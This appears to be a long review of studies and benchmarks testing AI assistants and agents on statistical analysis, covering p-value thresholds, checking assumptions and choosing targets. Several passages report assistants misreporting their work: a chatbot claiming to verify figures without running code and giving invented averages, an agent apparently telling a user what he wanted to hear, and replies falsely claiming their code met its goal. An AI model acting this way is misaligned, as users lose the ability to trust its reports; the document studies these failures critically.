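Some of Rovetta and Mansournia's objections are less fair. When Copilot wrote that larger samples give narrower intervals, they replied with an example in which the larger sample comes from a far more variable population. They also criticized both assistants for a poor grasp of S-values, which express a p-value as the number of heads in a row that would be equally surprising from a fair coin (a p-value of 0.05 is a little more surprising than four heads in a row). Rovetta had written a paper proposing S-values as a replacement for p-values.

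Their complaint about thresholds has held up better. McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude summaries of invented studies and varied only the p-value. In one summary, patients in the first group lived 8.2 months on average and those in the second 7.5, and the model had to say which group in the study had lived longer. The p-value is irrelevant to that question. Across this and two other questions, the models' answers changed abruptly when the p-value crossed 0.05 or 0.10, and newer or larger versions were not necessarily better. Adding the American Statistical Association's warning against thresholds to the prompt did not help and arguably made the answers worse.

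### Reports from 2025 and 2026

In Mind Matters' *Large Language Models* (2025), Gary Smith, an emeritus professor of economics at Pomona College, describes giving five assistants an exercise from his statistics teaching. A children's baseball league has enough players for six teams in its upper division and six in its lower one, but it forms seven and five. The exercise asks how this affects the average quality in each division. Both averages fall, because the players who move up were among the best in the lower division and are among the weakest in the upper. Smith asked each assistant twice, and six of the ten answers were right. GPT-5 first answered that the lower division would improve and then, in a new chat, that it would get worse. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 also changed from a wrong answer to a right one, but it justified the right one by claiming that the promoted players were the weakest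 in the lower division.

In another piece for Mind Matters (2025), GPT-5 needed five attempts to explain the joke that migrants from Oklahoma to California raised the average intelligence of both states. This can happen only if the migrants' average is below Oklahoma's and above California's. GPT-5 named the effect correctly on its first attempt, but began its numerical example with an average of 95 for Oklahoma and 105 for California, which makes the effect impossible.

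Smith also put an investment question to the five assistants twice, and four of the ten answers were right. He concludes that the models are inconsistent because they are unintelligent. Twenty answers to two questions are too few to support that conclusion. *Retroactively Validated Hype* (2026) also describes Smith as an economist with a sideline in debunking AI, so he is not a neutral collector of cases. The contradictory answers still matter to a user who asks once and cannot tell whether the answer is right.

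The most favourable report is Bob Carpenter's *Show, don't tell*. In September 2025, he asked GPT-5 to speed up a model written in Stan, a programming language for statistics. The model relates an outcome y to a predictor x that is measured only with error. Carpenter's version treated the true x of every observation as an unknown to estimate and ran very slowly. Since every distribution involving x was normal, he suspected that algebra could remove these unknowns, but he says he is terrible at that kind of algebra.

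GPT-5 did it correctly at the first attempt. Suppose the true x varies around a mean μ with variance τ², and the recorded value x* adds an error with variance s². Once x* is known, the uncertainty left about x has variance

v = 1 / (1/τ² + 1/s²)

and the best estimate of x is

m = v(μ/τ² + x*/s²)

which weights the mean and the recorded value by their precision. The outcome y then has mean a + bm and variance σ² + b²v, where a and b are the intercept and slope and σ² is the ordinary noise in y. The last term is there because uncertainty about x, multiplied by the slope, becomes extra uncertainty about y. The new program no longer has to estimate a separate x for each observation.

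Carpenter compared the new version's results with those from a much longer run of the original model, and they agreed. The original had yielded roughly one independent draw for every hundred steps, and the new version yielded about one for every two. Carpenter, rather than GPT-5, supplied this check, and he still planned to work through the algebra himself. The statistician Andrew Gelman replied that he would usually rather keep the true values in the model, because that makes it easier to extend. He did not dispute GPT-5's mathematics.

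Two researchers who tried Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, found that it ran analyses better than it interpreted them. One of them, Pepinsky (2026), reports in *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice* that it wrote and ran regression code faster and better than he could. But when it interpreted the output, it made mistakes about basic regression results in several of his test cases, and it seemed to be guessing what he wanted to hear. He thinks he could have a draft article in ten minutes, probably with correct computations and wrong conclusions. The post doesn't reproduce any of the faulty interpretations, so readers can't check them.

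Jessica Hullman (2026) describes one such misreading in *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*. She gave Claude Code the data from her own study of how people label images when shown the uncertainty of a model's predictions. She asked it to reproduce the results and then run a multiverse analysis, which repeats an analysis under many defensible choices to see whether the conclusion holds. The work went much faster than if she or a graduate student had done it. At first Claude Code looked only at overall effects, and she had to correct it because the paper's hypotheses concerned particular conditions. Then it summarised the results by counting how many versions of the statistical model gave a significant effect.

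Hullman objects that the versions are not a random sample of anything. If 12 of 20 versions are significant and the analyst adds ten near-copies of the significant ones, the share rises from 60% to 73%, although nobody has learned anything new about the participants. The assistant ran the robustness check competently, but the summary gave the user a number with no clear meaning.

### The three data sets and the review pass

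The most detailed recent report is *I Asked ChatGPT to Analyze 3 Datasets*, published by KDnuggets in September 2026. In it, Nate Rosidi, a data scientist who teaches analytics, gave GPT-5.6 Terra small files on shipments, regional sales and Olympic athletes and asked the sort of questions a business team asks. He then pasted each answer into a new session and told the model to verify every number because executives would see it. The table shows four of the claims and the result of the review.

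| Subject | First answer | What was wrong | After the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average delivery time | 2.6 days | Measured from shipping; from the customer's order it is 6.09 days | Approved |
| Trend in shipping times | Getting faster, from 3.2 days to 1.0 | Most recent orders had not arrived yet | Approved |
| Orders delivered so far | 22 of 50 | The file has 40 orders | Corrected |
| Height and winning a medal | Barely matters; medallists 0.3 cm taller | 226 of 352 rows had no height | Conclusion reversed, using invented averages |

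The shipping trend is the clearest case of a plausible wrong conclusion. The file ended on January 21. By then, 12 of the 15 orders from the first week had arrived, but only 3 of the 10 from the third week had. Those three had arrived quickly, since a slow order from that week would still have been in transit. The review included the correct count of 18 undelivered orders and corrected the total, but it also endorsed the trend, which the missing deliveries had produced.

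In the review session on the athletes, the chatbot ran no code. It still reported "true" averages, one of which no consistent grouping of the file can produce, and said that taller athletes do seem to win more medals. This is the fourth kind of failing described earlier, a report of a check that never took place. The chatbot also never mentioned the missing heights. Athletes with a recorded height had won a medal 54% of the time and the others 23%, so the rows that remained were not typical of the file.

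*I tested AI tools on data analysis* (Online Journalism Blog, 2025) points out that users can open an assistant's code to see how it produced a result. Rosidi's sales question shows the limits of relying on this. ChatGPT showed a snippet of code it had not run and wrote figures underneath, including a total of $3.68 million for one region. That region's sales column added up to 3,675, with no unit stated. A second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, ran its code but still wrote that the region was more than 60% ahead of two others combined, when the actual gap was 2.8%.

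Rosidi's headline says that ChatGPT made the same mistakes every time, but in his own results Luna, working without time pressure, spotted the false shipping trend unprompted and opened its answer with a warning. His corrected delivery time of 6.09 days is very likely too low as an average for all 40 orders, because it covers only the 22 that had arrived. The trend was false for the same reason.

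A significance test, a normality check and validation would not have caught the wrong choice of dates. A test on the delivered orders might have given the false trend a small p-value. To catch the mistake, an analyst had to ask what the columns meant and why some cells were empty.

### Where the critics contradict each other

Matloff criticizes an answer for relying on p-values, and Rovetta and Mansournia object to any verdict based on a threshold. Rosidi criticizes the review of the athletes for reporting a correlation that a test would not have supported (p = 0.87). An assistant could satisfy all of them by giving the size of the difference, its uncertainty and the number of rows used. Rosidi's p-value shows only that the 126 usable rows are compatible with no relationship. His better point is that those rows cannot settle whether there is one.

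The other reports also weaken Matloff's claim that ChatGPT was ignorant of practical significance. When one of Ordak's questions presented a p-value of 0.049 as a scientific discovery, ChatGPT advised looking at the effect size. It told Rovetta and Mansournia that a p-value does not measure an effect's size or importance. These were separate conversations and may have involved different versions, but they suggest that the model could distinguish statistical from practical significance when a question pointed towards the difference, and did not raise it unprompted when a user needed it.

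Experts also overlook things. The 2023 blogger warned that someone who knows enough to judge an answer will unconsciously fill its gaps. This may have happened in the log, which reproduces ChatGPT's code for weighted least squares, a method that gives noisier observations less influence. The code calculates a weight for each predictor, but the method needs one for each observation. The blogger criticises other items on the same list but not this one. Two of the five data sets that Ordak typed into ChatGPT contain more values than patients, such as 16 cough ratings for 15 people. Ordak's comments do not mention this, though a careful consultant would have asked about it before choosing a test.

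The sharpest disagreement is over rank-based tests. Ordak repeatedly criticises ChatGPT for not recommending them when samples are small or not normally distributed, while the blogger criticises it for recommending them on those grounds. The blogger argues that the choice should depend on what the user wants to know. The previous section's evidence on normality mostly favours the blogger. Ordak printed the data, so readers can check how much the choice of test mattered.

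In one example, Ordak calls the t-test the wrong choice for comparing a blood protein in 20 patients before and after treatment. The level fell in 19 of the 20. The t-test gives a p-value of about 0.0002 and the rank-based alternative an even smaller one, so the user would reach the same conclusion either way. In another example, Ordak rejects ChatGPT's choice of correlation coefficient for two blood measurements in 12 asthma patients because the sample is small. The choice matters here, since the ordinary (Pearson) correlation is 0.48, with a p-value of about 0.11, while the rank (Spearman) correlation is 0.58, with a p-value of about 0.05. But one patient, with a high value on the first measurement and the lowest on the second, affects the result more than the choice of coefficient does. Without that patient, the two correlations would be about 0.73 and 0.78. A scatter plot and a warning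 about that patient would help a user more than either coefficient.

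## Tests of chatbot answers against known correct answers

Case reports cannot give an error rate, so other researchers ask assistants a fixed set of questions and score the replies against known answers. To reply correctly, an assistant must choose the right columns, method and checks, and then compute the right numbers. Assistants that run code now make few mistakes in routine computing, and most of the errors in these tests come from those choices.

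### Computing the numbers

Early chatbots were weak at arithmetic because they produced numbers as they produced words, by predicting likely text. *Efficacy and limitations of ChatGPT as a biostatistical problem-solving tool* (Ignjatović and Stevanović, 2023) tested ChatGPT on ten problems from a handbook of medical statistics. GPT-3.5 solved five at the first attempt and GPT-4 solved six. In one problem, GPT-3.5 could not add up the patients in a table. GPT-4 reached all ten answers within three attempts, but in some cases only after the researchers had supplied the correct formula or even the result. With only ten problems, a score of six is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

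Running code removed most of these errors. When Ruta and colleagues gave GPT-4 a file on 2,740 hospital patients, it returned correct means, standard deviations and medians in all ten trials. *A Comparative Evaluation of Statistical Product and Service Solutions (SPSS) and ChatGPT-4* found that the two gave identical t-test results, although some follow-up comparisons between groups did not match.

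In *Confirming SPSS Results With ChatGPT-4 and o3-mini Models*, Strale, Riddle and colleagues (2025) used SPSS, a standard statistics program, to run 14 analyses of data on therapy for autistic people. They asked two OpenAI models for the same analyses, naming the test and the columns in each prompt. The simple results agreed almost exactly. The table shows the largest disagreements and the explanation that the printed figures suggest for each.

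| Analysis | SPSS | Assistant | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of age with first score | 0.111 | 0.317 (o3-mini) | Upper end of the confidence interval, reported as the correlation |
| Rank correlation of the same two columns | 0.058 | 0.595 (o3-mini) | The p-value, reported as the correlation |
| R-squared, regression with three predictors | 0.971 | 0.958 (both models) | SPSS used 85 rows, the models about 92 |
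| Adjusted R-squared, effects of gender and age group | −0.042 | 0.429 (o3-mini) | Variation measured from zero instead of from the average |
| p-value, gender and eight outcomes at once | 0.441 | 0.856 (both models) | SPSS used 99 rows, the models 19 |

When Strale and colleagues asked o3-mini for the first correlation alone, it gave the correct 0.111, with a p-value of 0.311. When they asked for six correlations together, it gave 0.317 for the same pair, with a p-value below 0.001. All six correlations in that answer match the upper ends of SPSS's confidence intervals to within rounding, so o3-mini probably copied them from the wrong column. The researchers attribute such differences to the models' computational assumptions, but the causes look simpler.

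In the last row of the table, the models' arithmetic is correct, but they somehow used only 19 rows of data, a fifth of the file. A user who saw only the p-value would have had no reason to suspect this. In the regression, the extra rows are probably people whose age was missing. SPSS left them out, while the models seem to have kept them, either by filling in a value or in some other way.

Strale and colleagues made a copying mistake of their own in discussing the regression. They call o3-mini's coefficient of 44.909 unrealistically inflated, but that number is the t statistic, the coefficient divided by its standard error. The coefficient was 0.987, fairly close to SPSS's 1.141.

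Some disagreement with SPSS came from the choice of test and was not a mistake. To compare two groups, both models used Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to vary by different amounts, while the SPSS result came from a test that assumes equal variation. Welch's test is the safer choice here because the smaller group, of 22 people, varied more than the larger group of 68. The p-values were 0.77 and 0.735, so neither test found a statistically significant difference.

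In one disagreement, ChatGPT-4 omitted a check. The researchers asked for a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which tests whether the average changes when the same people are measured several times. The standard version assumes sphericity, meaning that people's changes between two occasions vary by the same amount whichever two occasions are compared. If that assumption fails, the p-value comes out too small. The usual correction lowers the degrees of freedom, the numbers that determine how large a test statistic must be to be significant. SPSS lowered the first of them from 2 to 1.19, which indicates a serious violation. ChatGPT-4 reported only the uncorrected result, and o3-mini lowered the figure to 1.56, which does not match SPSS. The change over time was so strong that the p-value was tiny in every version, but in a borderline case ChatGPT-4's omission could have turned a non-significant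 result into a significant one.

### Choosing the method

Ruta and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could choose a method. A biostatistician worded eight questions so that each would lead to one particular test, and the researchers asked ChatGPT each question ten times at each of three levels of detail. The basic prompt contained the question, the variables, and instructions to suggest a method, verify the assumptions, switch methods if any assumption failed, and report the result. The intermediate prompt added instructions for cleaning the data and ways to assess the assumptions. The advanced prompt also named a test.

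| Prompt | Expected method | Expected assumptions covered | Correct values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 47.5% | 43.8% | 32.5% |
| Intermediate | 85.0% | 85.0% | 81.3% |
| Advanced | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |

Under the scoring rules, a reply that used an unexpected method also failed in the other two columns, so the low figure for assumptions is a poor measure of checking. When ChatGPT chose the expected method after a basic prompt, it covered the expected assumptions in 35 of 38 replies. But every prompt included an instruction to cover assumptions, so the study can't show how often ChatGPT would have checked them unasked.

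Some of the failures were also mild. ChatGPT chose the chi-squared test in all ten basic trials that called for it, but scored zero on the values each time because the Python function it used applies a small-sample correction by default. The correction hardly matters with 2,740 patients, but it moved the result by more than the 1% that the researchers allowed. These ten replies account for most of the gap between 47.5% and 32.5%.

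When asked whether hospital charges differed between men and women, ChatGPT was expected to choose a t-test, but after the basic prompt it chose something else all ten times. Hospital charges are usually very skewed, and a formal normality test on thousands of rows will detect even slight skew. ChatGPT may have followed its instructions by testing for normality and switching to a rank-based method when the data failed. Once the prompt explained how to assess the assumptions, it chose the t-test every time. A statistician could defend either method, so "incorrect" here partly means "different from the biostatistician's choice".

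In the 80 basic replies, ChatGPT tended to get a given question right nearly every time or wrong nearly every time, with scores for method of 10, 9, 9, 7, 2, 1, 0 and 0 out of ten. By the design-effect formula used earlier for customers of the same shop, these replies give about as much information about ChatGPT's accuracy on questions in general as 11 replies to 11 different questions. The improvement from basic to intermediate prompts is large enough to take seriously, but the percentages would probably be quite different with another eight questions.

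StatQA, an older test, has many more questions, 11,623 in all. To write each one, Zhu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good Statisticians?*, picked a method and columns in a real table that suited it, used software to check that the method's conditions held, and then wrote a question to fit. The model was given a description of the table and had to name the relevant columns and every method that applied. An answer with a missing or extra method was marked wrong.

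On a sample of 1,163 questions, GPT-4o scored 44.2% without help and 64.8% when the researchers added a worked example and a list of each method's conditions. Without help, it got 86.5% of the questions on descriptive statistics right, but only 19.5% of those on tables of counts.

Zhu and colleagues also tested six postgraduates on 117 of the questions. The three statistics students scored 23.3% from memory and 53.5% with the conditions in front of them, and the three from other sciences scored 18.1% and 34.5%. GPT-4o did better than the statistics students in both cases. The students' scores probably reflect the strict marking more than their competence. Someone who correctly recommends one suitable test, as a consultant would, fails the question if a second test was also suitable.

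The students most often misidentified the kind of question, for example by choosing a test of correlation when the question was about variances. The models usually recognised the kind of question but chose methods whose conditions the data did not meet. The models' mistakes are more worrying for someone seeking advice, because a method of the right general type looks plausible.

StatQA tests whether a model can use a diagnostic that somebody else has run, not whether it would check those conditions itself, because the description of the table already states whether each column is normally distributed. It also applies the normality condition to whole columns rather than to residuals.

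GPT-4o is long out of date, and StatQA is now used partly to train models. A small Llama model that Zhu and colleagues trained on similar questions scored 77.1%, well above GPT-4o. Training on StatQA helped only partly with complete analyses. In *Fisher-R1*'s experiments on P-Bench, a benchmark of whole hypothesis tests, the better of two models trained on StatQA reached the right conclusion in about 75% of the easier tasks but produced a nearly correct p-value in only 39%.

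### A request that names no checks

Most users do not tell an assistant which assumptions to check. Devage Dona (2026), in *Assessing Accuracy and Reliability of AI-Generated Statistical Interpretations*, came closer to ordinary use by uploading two raw files, one on 5,000 students and one on heart patients, without explaining the columns. The prompt asked for a complete report with descriptive statistics, correlations, significance tests and interpretation, but did not mention assumptions.

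Claude Sonnet 4.6 examined the distributions, considered the assumptions of its t-tests and regression, and suggested alternatives where the assumptions failed. ChatGPT (GPT-5) and Gemini 3 Flash did not check the assumptions behind their significance tests, and they fitted no proper regression to the heart data. Devage Dona counted four omissions for each of them and none for Claude. All three said too little about confounding variables, which are outside factors that can produce a relationship between two columns. Their numbers were mostly accurate, though. A user who verified every figure in the ChatGPT report would have found little wrong and could still have missed that ChatGPT had not checked the assumptions.

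The overall scores show this difference less clearly than the error counts do. Devage Dona rated each reply from 1 to 5 on five dimensions and combined the ratings into a weighted average. Claude scored 4.84, Gemini 3.99 and ChatGPT 3.86. "Limitation awareness", the dimension that includes discussing assumptions, has a weight of only 10%. An assistant with the lowest mark on it and full marks on the other four would still average 4.6, which counts as suitable for independent use on the paper's scale.

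Some of the judgements are open to challenge. Devage Dona says ChatGPT and Gemini hallucinated a variable called "heart disease" that was not in the file. However, the usual version of this public data set grades the disease from 0 to 4 in a column named "num", which analysts routinely convert to a yes-or-no variable, and the two assistants may have done the same. Gemini 3 Flash is a lightweight model built for speed, so its result is weak evidence about Google's best models. Two data sets and one prompt are enough to show that assistants can differ in whether they check assumptions unasked, but too few to support calling any of them "highly reliable".

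*SleuthBench* (2026) gives models a table containing a planted signal, access to Python, and a question that the signal answers. Six recent models got 83.8% of the questions about data quality right, but only 41.9% of those about which columns contribute to a result. To answer the second kind, a model must decide which relationships to examine and which diagnostic to run. Scores on these questions ranged from 18.8% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 71.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

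The benchmark also uses two wordings for its questions. The data scientist's version often names the diagnostic, while the business version may describe only a practical worry, which the model must translate into a statistical check. Accuracy was 67.1% on the data scientist's version and 62.1% on the business version, a modest gap that puts people like the shop owner at a disadvantage.

### Results on either side of a threshold

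An assistant must also interpret results. McShane and colleagues, whose study of significance thresholds appears among the case reports, tested this skill without any data analysis. They ran each of twelve models from 2024 a hundred times on every version of three questions, with p-values that included 0.049 and 0.051.

In the question about prediction, 52% of patients recovered on Drug A and 44% on Drug B. The model had to say whether a new patient would be more likely to recover on A, less likely, equally likely, or whether nobody could tell. With no earlier evidence about the drugs, the probability that A is better is roughly

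1 − p/2

which is 97.55% when p is 0.049 and 97.45% when it is 0.051. Yet every version of ChatGPT shifted its answers sharply between the two. In its explanations, ChatGPT 4o described the first p-value as evidence of a difference and the second as not enough evidence. A cautious statistician might answer "cannot be determined" in both cases, but could not justify changing the answer between them.

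The wording of the question had a large effect, though not always the one the researchers expected. Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest Claude model in the study, answered the prediction question well until they added the American Statistical Association's principles on p-values. Its answer then began to change depending on whether the p-value was above or below 0.05. McShane and colleagues suspect that warning a model about p-values leads it to give them more weight.

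The models did considerably better on the question about which group of patients had lived longer when each answer option began with "Speaking only of the subjects who took part in this particular study". Without those words, Claude 3 Sonnet answered 1,566 of 3,000 times that the two groups had lived equally long. Several ChatGPT versions also did well when asked which drug to recommend, although their answers had switched at the threshold when they were asked to predict recovery from the same figures. A user may therefore get a sensible recommendation and a faulty interpretation of the same trial.

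Researchers had given similarly inconsistent answers to these questions in earlier studies, as had statisticians to a lesser degree. The models probably learned this inconsistency from published papers. OpenAI's o3-mini, a later model designed to reason before answering, also switched its answers at 0.05 on the questions about prediction and recommendation. Companies have since replaced all these models, so the study is better evidence of how the mistake arises than of how often it happens today.

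### Code that predicts the wrong outcome

The most recent of these studies concerns a mistake that none of the three checks in the shop example would catch. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 models to write code for predicting risk in child welfare, healthcare and employment. In the child-welfare task, hotline workers decide which reports about children to investigate. They need to know how likely a child is to be reported again if nobody steps in. But past records include many children whose families were investigated and received services, which may have lowered the children's risk.

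In an invented group of 100 similar children, half would be reported again without help. Workers investigated 80 of them, and the services cut that group's rate to 20%. The records then contain 16 new reports among the 80 and 10 among the other 20, or 26% overall. A model fitted to all the records will estimate the risk for such a child at 26%, although the risk without help is 50%. Workers who rely on that estimate could dismiss the cases in which intervention does the most good.

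Y is the recorded outcome, X is what the workers know about the child, and T is whether they intervened (1) or not (0). Ordinary code estimates the average of Y given X. The workers need the average of Y given X among cases with T = 0, and the simplest remedy is to fit the model only to those cases. Validation would not reveal the mistake, because the held-back records contain the same mixture of children with and without an intervention, so the faulty model would predict them well.

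Zhang and Coston wrote seven prompts, from one with no guidance to one that specified the target, the assumption and the procedure. They collected 30 replies per model for each prompt and data set, 9,240 in all. The table gives the share of replies whose code estimated the right quantity.

| Prompt | Models | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | Six tested in August | 0% | 0% | 20% |
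| No guidance | Five newer, tested in September | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Plain description of the setting | Six tested in August | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Plain description of the setting | Five newer, tested in September | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Full specification | Six tested in August | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Full specification | Five newer, tested in September | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The newer group, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, needed only an ordinary description of how the intervention affects outcomes and when people would use the predictions. These models clearly had the statistical knowledge, but without that description they mostly did not apply it, except in the employment task. That task's data come from a job-training study famous in research on cause and effect, and Zhang and Coston suspect that the models' training data included discussions of it.

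The researchers also compared the code with the explanation that came with it. In 86 (57%) of the newer models' unguided child-welfare replies, the explanation acknowledged that past decisions affect the outcomes, but the code did not account for this. This resembles an ignored diagnostic, except that 63 of the 86 replies warned that the code did not estimate the risk without intervention. A user who read the warning could ask for a corrected version, but anyone who ran the code without reading the text would have the wrong model.

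False claims were less common. Zhang and Coston called a reply misleading if it wrongly claimed that its code estimated the intended outcome, or if it described the code inaccurately. Among the August models, 8.1% of replies were misleading when the prompt described the setting and 3.8% when it gave no guidance. A fuller description of the goal seems to have led some models to claim they had met it. The newer models' rates were 0.15% and 1.1%.

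The models failed to mention assumptions much more often. Fitting the statistical model only to untreated cases works if, among people who look the same in the records, the decision to intervene had nothing to do with their underlying risk. It fails if hotline workers heard something worrying on the phone that never reached the database. When the models were told to use this procedure, nearly all their code was right, but only 2.4% of the August models' replies and 21.1% of the newer models' replies mentioned any assumption it depends on. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception in the child-welfare task, mentioning one in 29 of 30 replies. Telling a model which procedure to use can therefore produce correct code without the user learning what could make the results wrong.

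### Graders, ageing results and helpful prompts

Zhang and Coston had 9,240 replies, too many to read closely, so they used Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models under test, to score them without running the code. They checked its scores against one author's judgements. For 104 of 105 replies from the newer models, the two agreed on whether the code estimated the right quantity. Agreement was lower on some measures of the explanations, so the figures for those measures are less certain.

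AI grading is harder to trust when the task is open-ended. *StatABench* (2026) uses a model to grade whole analysis reports, and for some of its simpler questions a model also wrote the reference answer, based on the output of a Python function. Such a grader can compare numbers reliably, but it may not detect a missing check if it tends to omit the same check from its own analyses.

*StatEval* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on textbook problems and on theorems from recent statistics journals. The best models scored about 90% on the textbook problems. GPT-5.4 had the highest score on the journal theorems, 61.7%, which fell to 51.3% when the prompt gave no intermediate results to build on. GPT-5.4-mini graded each proof three times and the study averaged the results. Using a grader from the same family may have raised GPT-5.4's score a little. Models have since become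 much better at proofs, so the journal scores are out of date. The textbook result is more relevant here, because if models already know nearly everything in the textbooks, ignorance cannot be the main reason they leave out checks that every textbook describes.

Exam scores still vary widely by model. In the three multiple-choice statistics exams of *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Grok 4.3 scored highest overall at 78.1% and Gemini 2.0 lowest at 54.8%, and newer versions of a model usually beat older ones. Results can also become outdated quickly. A plain description of the setting worked about half the time for one of Zhang and Coston's two groups of models and almost always for the other. Part of that gap reflects model size, because the August group included small, cheap models such as Claude Haiku 4.5.

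The help given in the prompts is the most serious limitation for judging whether assistants omit checks. Strale and colleagues named the test, Zhu and colleagues stated which columns were normal, and Ruta and colleagues asked the assistant to verify the assumptions even in their basic prompt, while the shop owner did none of these things. Of the prompts that left the checks to the assistant, Devage Dona's is the closest to the owner's question, and two of the three assistants that received it did not check their assumptions.

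## Benchmarks of agents that run the whole analysis

An agent that runs its own code can plot the residuals, test the assumptions and refit the model, while a text-only reply can only recommend these steps. If assistants left out checks only because they could not run them, agents should have largely solved the problem. In benchmarks of whole analyses, agents do run most of the necessary diagnostics, but they don't always get them right. Even when they do, they often continue with an analysis that the result has ruled out.

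Few benchmarks can show this. According to *StatABench*, most tests of data-science agents measure general skill with data rather than hypothesis testing or regression diagnostics. For example, *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 104 questions about company-style databases. The best agent got 57% right, and 90% of the wrong answers came from a faulty plan or faulty code rather than from looking in the wrong place. But the researchers excluded open-ended questions, such as why sales are falling, because these have no single stable answer. The shop owner's question about what drives sales is also open-ended.

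### P-Bench and the hidden p-value

P-Bench, the benchmark of hypothesis tests that *Fisher-R1* introduced, has 425 tasks from published papers in economics and biology and from teaching material in medical statistics. The researchers reran each original analysis and used the resulting p-value and decision as the correct answers. Without seeing these answers, the agent has to choose a method, report a p-value and decide whether the result is significant at the 5% level.

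The loose score counts only the decision. The strict score also requires a p-value close to the hidden one, after converting both with

z(p) = Φ⁻¹(1 − p/2)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The result is the number of standard errors from zero that would produce the p-value, such as 1.96 for 0.05. The agent's z must be within 0.5 of the reference. In one task, the agent has to find out whether mutations in a gene called PTEN are associated with the spread of colorectal cancer in 2,396 tumour samples. The reference analysis gives a p-value of 0.0146, which is a z of 2.44. The strict score therefore accepts anything from about 0.003 up to 0.05, where the decision would change.

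OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was the strongest commercial model in the study, and the table shows its average over three attempts at each task. A task counted as hard if its reference method needed careful specification, as survival models do, or if the researchers had planted a flaw in the data, such as outliers.

| GPT-5.4's answer | 203 easier tasks | 222 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decision | 92.9% | 58.3% |
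| Correct decision, z within 1 of the reference | 72.6% | 38.4% |
| Correct decision, z within 0.5 of the reference | 64.7% | 30.5% |

There are only two possible decisions, so random guessing would get about half of them right. GPT-5.4's score on the hard tasks was not much higher, at 58.3%. Almost half of its correct decisions there came with a p-value that did not match the reference, so it may have reached some of them by luck.

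A coin flip is an imperfect comparison because an agent scores zero both for a wrong decision and for returning no readable answer. An older open model, GPT-OSS-120B, made the correct decision in only 48.1% of attempts on the easier tasks, yet it succeeded at least once in three attempts on 86.2% of those tasks. Unfinished or unreadable answers probably explain much of that difference.

In *Fisher-R1*'s main example, the agent has to determine whether the number of mutations in a tumour is associated with its purity, the share of cells in the sample that are cancerous. A few tumours have extreme values. GPT-5.4 detected these outliers but still fitted a linear regression, and reported a significant association. Spearman's rank correlation is not significant, which matches the hidden answer.

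An invented example shows how so few points can have this effect. Two measurements on 50 tumours have a correlation of exactly zero. Adding one tumour that lies ten standard deviations above the average on both raises the ordinary correlation to 0.66, with a p-value below one in a million. The rank correlation rises only to about 0.06, with a p-value of about 0.7, because the new tumour ranks first out of 51 on both measurements however extreme its values are.

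GPT-5.4 ran the relevant check and found the problem, but then ignored it. Even so, its choice is easier to defend than the benchmark suggests. The rank test shows whether tumours with more mutations tend to have higher or lower purity, while the regression estimates how much average purity changes with each extra mutation. If the extreme tumours are genuine, a researcher may have good reason to want the regression, but the user then needs to know that the result depends on a handful of tumours.

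### One accepted answer per task

The strict score can fail an agent for taking a hypothesis literally, as one of the published examples shows. The hypothesis in that task is that therapy by phone *reduces* depression among elderly people living alone in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. The reference analysis gives a p-value of 0.876, which must come from a two-sided test (a test for a difference in either direction), because the estimated effect was a small reduction. An agent that took the wording literally could run a one-sided test on the same model and get 0.438. It would correctly conclude that the effect is not significant, but it would fail the strict score because its z would differ from the reference by 0.62.

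A task about deaths among seriously ill hospital patients lists 0.0001 as the correct p-value. This is probably the software's "<0.0001" with the "<" missing, since the analysis used 5,732 patients and found a large effect. If the true value is one in a million, an agent that reports it exactly will differ from the listed value by about one unit of z and will also fail.

The strict figure of 30.5% therefore understates how often GPT-5.4 produced a defensible analysis, but the published scores don't show by how much. Because several methods may suit one question, the researchers did not score the choice of method when they trained their own agent. They found no standalone arithmetic errors among that agent's failures. When it used the same rows and the same statistical model as the reference, its p-value was right. This agrees with the tests of single answers, in which most errors came from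 choosing the wrong data or method.

P-Bench also gives no credit for running diagnostics, so an agent that skipped every check but happened to pick the reference model would get full marks.

### Small errors in long analyses

A P-Bench task ends in one p-value, but most analyses involve dozens of decisions before that point. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (Zhang and Branson, 2026) tested two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, on those earlier steps. The agents were given the data, code and text of eight neuroscience papers. They had to convert recordings from mouse brains into a common format and then train a simple model on them to predict the animals' behaviour.

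In early trials, the agents often guessed what a column meant from its name and skipped basic consistency checks, such as whether the number of trials in the file matched the number in the paper. Zhang and Branson therefore wrote a long prompt that required these checks and a worksheet to record them. With that help, the agents got most steps right, but only 11 of 48 runs passed every measured test of the final result. Even rare errors add up over a long analysis. An agent that gets each of 20 independent decisions right 95% of the time will get all 20 right in only 36% of runs.

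Validation did not reliably reveal the mistakes. In one run, the agent averaged brain activity over time windows so wide that much of the detail disappeared. The resulting model still predicted held-back data better than the one built from the researchers' own conversion. A shop owner who tested forecasts on recent months could likewise get a good score from data that an agent had prepared wrongly. Some failures in the benchmark were harmless, though. Codex lost marks on one data set for recording time in seconds where the reference used minutes, although the prompt had not specified the unit.

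### When the check fails

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether agents act on a failed diagnostic. DMAIC stands for define, measure, analyse, improve and control, the five phases of a project in Lean Six Sigma, a method that companies use to improve quality. The method specifies which checks must pass before an analysis is valid. Engineers must show that a gauge gives consistent readings before they analyse the readings, and that a process is stable before they calculate how well it meets its specification.

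The benchmark has 97 tasks in 15 industrial projects, eight of which follow the course of real projects. Software generates the data, so the researchers could make versions of the same project in which a given check passes or fails. If it passes, the agent should go on to the next analysis. If it fails, the agent should stop or switch to an analysis that is still valid. An agent that always went on would get every passing version right and every failing version wrong, so the researchers need the scores on both to tell whether an agent is acting on the result of the check.

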